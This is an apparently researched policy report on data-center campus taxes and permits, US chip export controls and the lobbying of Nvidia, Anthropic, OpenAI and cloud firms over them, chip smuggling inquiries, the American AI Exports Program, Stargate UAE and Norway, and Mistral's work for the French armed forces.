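Estimates of construction jobs also vary widely. OpenAI forecasts 35,000, while the Energy Department's March fact sheet gave a figure of more than 10,000. Their estimates of permanent jobs are closer, with OpenAI forecasting 2,500 and the department more than 2,000. If the campus does cost $500 billion, that is about $200 million per permanent job, so local residents have good reason to consider taxes as well as employment.

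Those taxes are still under negotiation. The draft terms that Pike County (2026) published in November would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, SB Energy would pay schools and local governments up to $1.5 billion. It would pay $120 million of this by September 2029, whether or not any building was running. The rest would be about $5.4 million a year for each of up to 17 buildings, so the county would receive much less if the company built only a few.

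On November 24, residents questioned county officials about the plan for more than three and a half hours (Tackett, 2026, *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet*). They raised concerns about noise, water, contamination from the old uranium plant, and illness in their families. The county's lawyer told them that the terms are not binding and that nothing has been decided.

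Ohio has not approved all of the campus's power supply either. Its Power Siting Board set a public hearing for December 10, 2026, on a 1.77-gigawatt gas plant for the campus, according to O'Connell, in *Pike County Power Plant for Data Center Gets Dec. 10 Hearing*. The board can reject the power plant but has no authority over the data center.

In November, Texas gave VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines at Stargate Frontier, shortly after ending a two-month pause in such approvals. VoltaGrid's earlier permit covered less than half of what the campus needs. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned on pausing all data-center permits until the state adopted new safeguards, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. She takes office on January 19, 2027, and says she cannot stop projects that already have permits. Cleanview expects Texas to approve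 another four to eight gigawatts of gas plants for data centers before she takes office.

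## What have labs and chipmakers sought from chip export controls, and what have they got?

American data centers run mostly on Nvidia's chips, and Chinese companies want the same ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether they may buy them, using export controls that require a government license to sell certain goods to certain countries or buyers. Nvidia has lobbied for years to sell more in China. Anthropic has asked for stricter rules, OpenAI has mostly wanted easier sales to allies, and two of the big cloud companies have wanted priority in buying the chips.

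### How a chip control works

The bureau starts with a performance threshold, based mainly on total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,840. Since October 2023, data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have been on the control list. An exporter needs a license to sell a listed chip to China, and the bureau can grant the license, refuse it or attach conditions.

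Export license decisions depend heavily on the standard officials use. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant has an unusually good reason, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its merits. The government can therefore open a market worth billions of dollars by changing one phrase in a regulation, without changing any threshold.

The controls also apply to chips made abroad. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but under the foreign direct product rule the United States claims authority over goods that foreign factories produce with American technology.

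Chips are easier to control than anything else a lab needs. Anyone with a copy of a model can copy it again, and researchers can change employers or publish their methods. Data-center chips are expensive, labs need thousands of them, and very few companies can design or make them. Customs officers can also count and seize them. However, a Chinese lab can get around export controls by renting time on chips in another country.

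### Four years of changing rules

The first broad controls took effect in October 2022, and an update followed in October 2023. Both aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security called "critical for military advantage." The update was necessary because Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just under the original thresholds. Nvidia responded with an even slower chip, the H20.

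In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none, and most others faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of advanced models, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains. In May 2025, after protests from industry and foreign governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

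The replacement took 18 months. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes BIS as having discarded working controls before it had new ones ready. In the meantime, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were among the world's largest importers of AI chips, and data centers there rented computing power to Chinese companies.

Policy on direct sales to China changed even faster. The administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government a share of their revenue from chip sales to China. On December 8, Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in exchange for a 25 percent fee.

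The licensing rule for the H200 followed on January 15, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The rule limits eligible chips to a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, according to JD Supra (2026). This limit excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia had asked to sell those in China, but the administration never allowed it.

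Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales* (2026) lists the conditions for these shipments. Sales must not reduce the supply available to American customers, and shipments to China may not exceed half the quantity sold in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

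Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, pressed his staff to speed up H200 licenses, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had sought to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that these included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

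Far fewer chips arrived than were approved. None had shipped by May, and in July Kessler told Congress that H200 exports remained "trivial," as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. By then China was the main obstacle, because Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese processors and restricted H200 imports.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. The figure covers the whole Hopper generation, including the H20 and H200. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter. Most of those chips were probably not included in the quarter's sales, because $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 is only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price.

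On November 16 the bureau released the replacement for the Diffusion Rule. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, and gave no reason.

### The rule on rented chips

The new rule, in force since November 19, requires a license to send advanced chips to data centers anywhere that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s or H200s. Data centers that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

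The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might send them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipment, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Malaysian data-center company will therefore need a license to buy chips that Amazon or Microsoft can install in Malaysia without one. In effect, the exemption protects American cloud companies from local competitors.

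The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom credit their regulations to others. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets the phrase as a sign that the government was divided.

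The rule may also face trouble in court. The bureau had long advised companies that renting out computing power was not an export, since no chip or software goes to the customer. It had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act that would give it authority over such rentals. The bureau now maintains that much of this business has been illegal since 2023, when it barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have strong grounds to object to being told this three years later.

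### Was it 15 percent or 25?

News reports give different figures for the government's share because there was more than one arrangement. The August 2025 agreement was for 15 percent of revenue from the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, though Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. The December announcement was for 25 percent and covered the H200. Mint (2026) gives 15 to 20 percent for the January arrangement, but this doesn't match the announcement and probably mixes in the earlier figures.

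The government also collects money differently under the two arrangements. In August the companies agreed to give it part of their sales revenue, though Nvidia told investors weeks later that the government had published no regulation requiring this. For the H200, the government charges a 25 percent import duty when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan for testing, before they go on to China. The January rule encourages this detour because the easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026).

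Suppose Nvidia declares a value of $80 million for a batch of chips when they enter the United States, then sells them to a Chinese company for $100 million.

| Arrangement | Applied to | Government receives |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent revenue share (August 2025) | $100 million sale | $15 million |
| 25 percent revenue share, if taken literally | $100 million sale | $25 million |
| 25 percent import tariff | $80 million declared value | $20 million |

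A 25 percent tariff can yield less than 25 percent of the sale price if it is charged on a lower value. If the tariff had applied to the full price of all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's licensed sales, the government would have collected $600 million. It probably collected less, because the tariff may have been charged on a lower value and may not have applied to every chip. Nvidia has not disclosed how many chips were subject to it.

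The detour helps with a constitutional problem. Article I of the US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo instead of the cost of serving the ship. A revenue share has the same defect, since licensing a $100 million sale costs the government little more than licensing a $10 million one. The 2018 law behind the controls also bars the bureau from charging a fee to consider a license application. The government could argue that the companies agreed to pay, though they could not sell without its permission.

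On its face, an import tariff avoids the ban on export taxes. Critics can still object that this one is an export tax in substance, because it exempts chips bound for American data centers and so falls mainly on chips about to leave the country. That seems to me the better reading, though courts often give weight to the form of a tax. Nvidia and AMD would have the clearest right to sue, but they have little reason to challenge the deal that let them back into China.

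### What each company asked for

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in his statement to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that America does best "when the world’s AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Applied to China, the argument is that developers who learn to program Nvidia's chips keep buying them, while a ban sends them to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Kessler defended the January rule similarly, saying controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

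Nvidia has a clear financial interest in selling to China, where it earned about $17 billion, or 13 percent of its revenue, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Its argument also depends on Beijing's cooperation. China's refusal to let in most of the H200s suggests that its government would rather build up its own chip industry than have its developers rely on Nvidia. Nvidia can reply that the controls created this preference, and they probably did, but partly lifting them has not changed it.

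Anthropic wanted the Diffusion Rule kept and tightened. In an April 2025 statement, it asked for a lower limit on what middle-tier countries could buy without a license, more money for enforcement, and permission for countries that signed security agreements with the United States to buy more. In January 2025, Amodei had argued that well-enforced controls were the only thing that could stop China from acquiring millions of chips. A year later, he compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

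OpenAI also accepted the three tiers, but in its March 2025 proposals to the White House it asked for many more countries in the top one, an approach it called "commercial diplomacy." Countries that committed to using AI democratically would get American chips and models, and China would get neither. OpenAI could also sell its services and build data centers in each country added to the top tier.

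The cloud companies cared most about the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill from Senator Jim Banks of Indiana that would have let American customers buy advanced chips before chipmakers could sell them to China. Microsoft supported it publicly, and Amazon supported it privately in conversations with Senate staff. Both buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips and would have benefited greatly from guaranteed priority during a shortage. Microsoft had opposed the Diffusion Rule, which limited the data centers it could build in middle-tier countries. Its two positions are compatible as security policy, since most of those countries are friendly, but both would also have helped it get chips to its own data centers.

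Each company's position therefore fits its financial interests, though Anthropic's is the hardest to explain by interest alone. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and gains if they have fewer chips, but Amodei says it also lost several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He attacked the H200 sales only two months after Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. These are reasonably good signs of conviction, although a reputation for toughness on China is also useful in Washington.

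Nvidia's opposition to the GAIN AI Act conflicts with its stated principles. Huang told the senators in December 2026 that America should always get the most advanced chips first. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Banks pointed out that his bill had required this and that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. Huang replied that he did not know the details of the bill and did not recall calling it "detrimental" to the United States, though he had used that word with reporters a year earlier.

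### Who won

Nvidia got most of what it wanted in 2025. That December, with the White House's support, it persuaded Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act from the annual defense bill, and Trump allowed H200 sales to China. The cloud companies did not get the act they wanted, but the January rule gave them part of it by including a condition that protects American supply.

| Measure | Supporters | Opponents | Position in early December 2026 |
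|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide tiers (Diffusion Rule) | Anthropic; OpenAI, with a larger top tier | Nvidia, Microsoft | Never enforced; mostly repealed in November 2026 |
| H200 sales to China | Nvidia | Anthropic | Legal with a license, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Blackwell sales to China | Nvidia | Anthropic | Never allowed |
| GAIN AI Act | Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic | Nvidia | Dropped from the defense bill in December 2025 |

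Nvidia has sought permission to sell more advanced chips to China, while Anthropic has pushed for tighter controls. In 2025, Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to US buyers before selling them to China. Anthropic supported it. Congress left the measure out of its annual defense bill that December. The same month, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

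On December 3, shortly before Huang's hearing began, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, approved adding three chip bills to the new defense bill. Eastland reports that he was the last lawmaker who needed to agree. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act, Banks's successor to the GAIN AI Act, would ban sales of chips as capable as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and limit remote access to them. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a committee voted 42 to 2 for an earlier House version, which would have given Congress 30 days to block individual licenses. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by foreign companies such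 as the Dutch firm ASML.

The ban on Blackwell sales would change little at first, because Trump already opposes them. It would mainly prevent him from reversing himself, whether on his own or at Huang's urging. As Eastland describes it, the ban would also leave the H200 open to case-by-case licensing. The limits on remote access could cost Nvidia more. The bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule alone might cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said total revenue would not suffer because so many other customers were waiting. If she is right, a chip that goes to a Chinese company during a shortage is one another customer would have bought, which was Banks's argument for his bill.

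Anthropic is close to getting much of what it asked for, though the scandal at Nvidia helped its cause more than two years of its own arguments did.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed inquiries

Anthropic's April 2025 statement mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bellies and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales." In November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. A year later, he said under oath that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

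Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, before the Bloomberg interview, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang testified that he could not recall when he learned of this and that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. The listing and those findings are compatible, because a company may stop selling to a customer on suspicion, without proof. But "no diversion" was a much more confident statement than a company in that position should have made.

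Megaspeed did not need a license to buy advanced chips for Singapore at the time, but sending them on to China would have been illegal, and the Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation. According to the New York Times, Commerce Department agents had spent months on the case when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department then took over in late 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on November 23, 2026.

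Congress is investigating Nvidia and the officials who supervise it. Two House committees questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang for more than 11 hours and then heard from Teter, who lawmakers said had contradicted him. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of one of the committees, said Nvidia had the controls of a company that makes video game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The Senate committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

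Some of the accusations go beyond the public evidence. Senator Elizabeth Warren said in her opening statement that Nvidia had sold "nearly a million advanced chips to China" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If she meant the licenses that Mast disclosed, they were approvals to sell, they covered AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, and the records list the major orders as "not shipped" (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*).

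Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved, but one criminal case suggests the scale. The Romanian article *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială* reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to send about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. If the charges are true, this scheme alone moved technology worth slightly more than all of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its latest reported quarter.

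Nvidia now says it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where its chips are. Nvidia belongs to an industry group that had called such tracking untested and perhaps impossible.

### Do the controls slow Chinese labs?

Chinese companies behave as though chips are scarce. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November 2026 rule on rented computing "sets everyone back in China," according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Executives have some reason to exaggerate the harm, since complaints may help get a rule relaxed. But Chinese companies also rented chips in Southeast Asia, which they would have had less reason to do if they could have bought enough at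 home.

The effect of the controls on Chinese models is harder to find. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Supporters of controls can argue that the gap has persisted even though China has plenty of engineers and money, while opponents can argue that seven months is a poor return for the lost sales. Neither side can observe how far behind Chinese labs would have been without the controls, and other factors also affect the gap, including how much Chinese developers learn from American models once they are public.

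The model that made DeepSeek famous in the winter of 2024–25 was trained on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 export threshold and could legally sell to China until late 2023. Its success showed that a lab could do a great deal with a modest number of chips, but not that the controls had failed, because they did not cover the H800 when Nvidia was selling it there.

Leaks in the controls make the comparison harder still. The Indian Express describes a study of leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The study found numerical patterns suggesting that developers had trained the models on Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company could lawfully import. But the patterns would look the same whether a lab had smuggled the chips into China or rented them in Malaysia, so the study cannot show how much of the problem is smuggling.

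The controls have probably reduced the amount of AI that Chinese labs can run more than the quality of their best models. A lab can gather its scarce chips for one large training run, but serving millions of users takes chips continuously. This conclusion is tentative because Chinese companies could rent computing for most of the period. The November rule offers a better test. Data centers that already rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. If few of them get one, any effect on Chinese models should begin to show in the following months.

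## How do labs serve US policy abroad, and why do other states back their own?

The Commerce Department, which keeps the best American chips out of China, also helps American companies sell AI to much of the rest of the world. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directed the department to select and promote "full-stack" packages containing everything a foreign customer needs to run AI, from chips to applications. The department launched the American AI Exports Program that October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The stated aims were to extend the US lead in AI and to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

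### The export menu

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires a consortium, or group of companies, to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data preparation, models, security, and applications. A package for a health ministry might combine Nvidia servers, a system for labeling X-rays, an OpenAI model, security software, and a program that drafts discharge letters. American content should normally make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value, and Americans must normally own and control at least 51 percent of the company behind the model. Companies from China and other "countries of concern" cannot join, even as subcontractors.

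Consortia submitted 78 applications to the American AI Exports Program by the June 30 deadline, according to *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports Program* (2026). On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia. By then it was calling the program the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

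American commercial diplomats present these packages to foreign buyers as a menu. Consortium members may also get faster review of export licenses and referrals to federal lenders. The application form also let them request loans, guarantees, political risk insurance and equity investment. The government guarantees none of this support, and a consortium on the menu can still fail to get a license, a loan or a customer. For a company that already has sales offices abroad, the faster license review is probably worth the most, since a data center earns nothing until its chips arrive.

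Shortly before the announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would name Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 20 other companies "national champions," according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI ‘national champions’*. The label is generous by the five marks, because Commerce does not rank the proposals against each other and promises to designate every one it finds to be in the national interest. Companies on the list have some government support, but their competitors do too.

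The program's rules use the term "national champion" for foreign firms. In exceptional cases, a "National Champion Enterprise" from the buyer's country may supply the model or most of the hardware in that country's package. A package for France could, in principle, run a French model on American chips.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. The call for proposals partly addresses this objection by favoring packages for markets where American help could sway a buyer who might otherwise choose Chinese technology. But Commerce may designate a package for any foreign market, including countries like Germany, where Microsoft probably doesn't need diplomatic help to find customers.

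### What OpenAI offers a government

OpenAI had announced a similar program, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025, two months before Trump's order. Its first goal was ten projects. OpenAI offered to help governments build data centers on their own soil, supply versions of ChatGPT adapted to local languages and public services, keep improving the security of its models, and help raise a fund for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, OpenAI's American data-center venture.

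The announcement set no price, and who pays for the local data center varies. A company close to the ruling family leads construction in Abu Dhabi, while the plan in Norway relied on private investors.

OpenAI said it would coordinate these projects with the US government, whose strongest control is over the chips. Washington can refuse or set conditions on an export license for the United Arab Emirates, but a Norwegian tax office doesn't need its approval to buy ChatGPT subscriptions.

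Labs have also signed looser agreements. Britain signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Both were partly about using AI in public services, and neither obliged the government to buy anything.

### Stargate UAE

The first project under OpenAI for Countries was Stargate UAE, which the partners announced in May 2025. The Emirati AI company G42 is building it in Abu Dhabi, and the other partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It is the first part of a much larger UAE-US AI Campus. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

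| Part of the project | Planned size | Position in fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | Almost finished |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt, costing $30 billion | Under construction |
| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 gigawatts | Officials reconsidering the layout |

The partners had promised the first 200 megawatts by the end of 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes that phase as almost finished, so the site was probably not yet serving customers when the article appeared. The first phase would provide only 4 percent of the campus's total capacity.

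The project is part of a bargain between the two governments. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). An Abu Dhabi fund, MGX, was already one of Stargate's first investors.

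G42 has also promised that "what we build in the UAE, we will continue to match in the US," as Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* quotes it. The size of this commitment depends on whether G42 matches capacity or money. Stargate's American target works out at $50 billion per gigawatt, against $30 billion for the gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. Matching the capacity would therefore cost $50 billion, while matching the money would buy only 0.6 gigawatts. (The two estimates may not cover the same equipment.)

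On November 19, 2025, six months after the project's announcement, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). American companies with data centers in the UAE, such as Microsoft, get their own licenses.

Both approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, and the Bureau of Industry and Security checks compliance. The statement does not list the requirements, but a later deal with Qatar gives a better idea of them. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department (2026) said that Qatar had accepted rules on who may enter the data centers, who may use the chips remotely, and how operators must identify their customers.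 It described these rules as similar to those in earlier deals in the region.

Under that deal, Commerce will authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for use in Qatar through 2028. Qatar's national AI company, QAI, may have 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate there.

The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) discusses publishing the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for AI exports to the Gulf. Publishing the rules on customers and remote access seems sensible, though details of guards and cameras are better kept secret. With the rules public, other governments could see what they would have to accept, and critics could judge whether the rules would catch a Chinese company renting access through a shell firm.

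### Iranian missiles

Data centers in the Gulf have since faced wartime attacks, which nobody negotiating the bargain in 2025 had to plan for. In March 2026, soon after the war with Iran began, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of what they said was its location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

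Emirati officials are now rethinking the rest of the campus, six people told Reuters. Four of them said the single ten-square-mile campus will probably become a network of data centers around the country. The first phase is likely to go ahead at its current site, with some added protection. Officials are considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for military data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the details.

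These changes will cost money, though Reuters could not determine how much. They also weaken one of the Gulf's main attractions for a lab, because cheap energy and quick construction are worth less if the operator has to put the servers inside a mountain.

### A Norwegian comparison

Stargate Norway, which OpenAI announced in July 2025, involved much less diplomacy. Nscale, a British cloud company, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial investor, planned to each own half of the project. They chose a site near Narvik, in northern Norway, where hydropower is cheap and plentiful. They planned to start with 230 megawatts of capacity and install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, with OpenAI as a customer.

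Norway is a close ally that already bought American technology, so the project did not require its government to promise to cut ties with China or to match the investment in the United States. The Norwegian state took on little of the financial risk, but it had less influence over the result than Abu Dhabi did, because its main contribution was electricity and a customer can rent computers elsewhere.

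OpenAI stood to gain from both projects, but Washington had much less at stake in Norway, because no one seriously expected Oslo to hand its public services to a Chinese lab. A sale to a country that would have bought American anyway is worth as much to the company as any other, but it does very little to help Washington win countries over from China.

### Where OpenAI and Washington disagree

In the Gulf, OpenAI and the administration agree on the main points. Both want Emirati ministries to use American models, and both welcome Gulf money for data centers in Texas or Ohio. Their incentives differ on security, because OpenAI loses income for every month that officials spend settling security conditions, while most of the harm from any leak of chips to China would fall on the United States as a whole.

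OpenAI may also come to depend on the Gulf for capital. By early November 2026, it had signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A few Emirati institutions could then be OpenAI's customers, builders and shareholders. If the US Commerce Department wanted to suspend chip exports to Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would have several new reasons to lobby against the suspension.

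The Middle East Institute makes the best case for accepting such entanglements. It calls the contest with China a "compute marathon" that the side with more computing power wins, and argues that the United States therefore needs capacity in partner countries as well as at home. This is persuasive if data centers abroad add to American ones. But as long as Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, some chips sent to Abu Dhabi would otherwise have gone to Texas, where no foreign ruler could interfere with them.

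### What the host could lose

A host government also has reason to worry about American interference. If the US Commerce Department stopped granting export licenses, the chips already in the country would probably keep working, but the host could not easily replace or add to them, so it would fall behind over several years. If OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT, or the US government ordered it to, ministries could lose the service the same day. A data center in the host country would prevent this only if the host also had a copy of the model and the right to run it.

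The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives some idea of how disruptive losing an AI supplier can be. The Pentagon needed about seven months to move most of its classified work off Claude, even though it had its own copies of the model and several American labs were eager to take over the work. A small country with one supplier would have a harder time switching.

American policy toward a country can also change because of what a private company does. Under the November 2026 chip rule, which already added license requirements for five countries, Commerce will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion." The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists possible penalties, including import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. If a government fails to notice one dishonest data-center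 operator, all of its companies could therefore lose easy access to chips.

Sovereign AI is the usual name for a state's attempt to reduce these risks by controlling models, compute or suppliers itself. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) finds that many governments want this even if it costs more or means using less mature technology.

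### Mistral and the French armed forces

Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, is Europe's best-known developer of large language models. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement, reached in December 2025, that gives all its forces and departments access to Mistral's models and software. Several public research bodies, such as the atomic energy commission, can also use the agreement. The models run on infrastructure under French control, and the ministry's AI agency oversees the work.

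A framework agreement sets the terms for any orders a ministry places later. Like the $200 million ceilings on the Pentagon's awards, it is a poor guide to how much money the supplier will receive.

Holding the models on French machines protects the army against a sudden cutoff, as the Pentagon was protected with Claude. France's supplier, Mistral, is also under French law. An American president can order an American lab to stop delivering new versions to Paris but has no such direct power over Mistral.

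This independence does not extend to hardware. In June 2025 Mistral announced a data center south of Paris with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. France can buy these chips freely, as other close US allies can, but only as long as Washington allows it.

Mistral has the first of the five marks. The ministry chose it for the entire armed forces, and in February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT.

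The French state gives Mistral real but limited support. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, is a shareholder, but it also invests in many other start-ups. Private money matters more. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025.

Protection from rivals is even weaker. French companies can buy American models, and many do, but a ministry that insists on French-controlled infrastructure makes it harder for an American bidder to win its contracts. Mistral serves state aims by working for the army, but a company might well take such work for profit alone.

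Mistral lacks the fifth mark, which requires a particular company decision that officials changed, because no such decision is publicly known. French law lets the government block a foreign takeover of a company in a sensitive field such as AI. That could be a powerful veto, but having the power is not enough to meet the mark.

By these criteria, Mistral is a partial national champion, and a much healthier company than CII, the computer maker that de Gaulle's government created in the 1960s. Private customers choose Mistral and private investors fund it, so the French government has less control over it than it had over CII.

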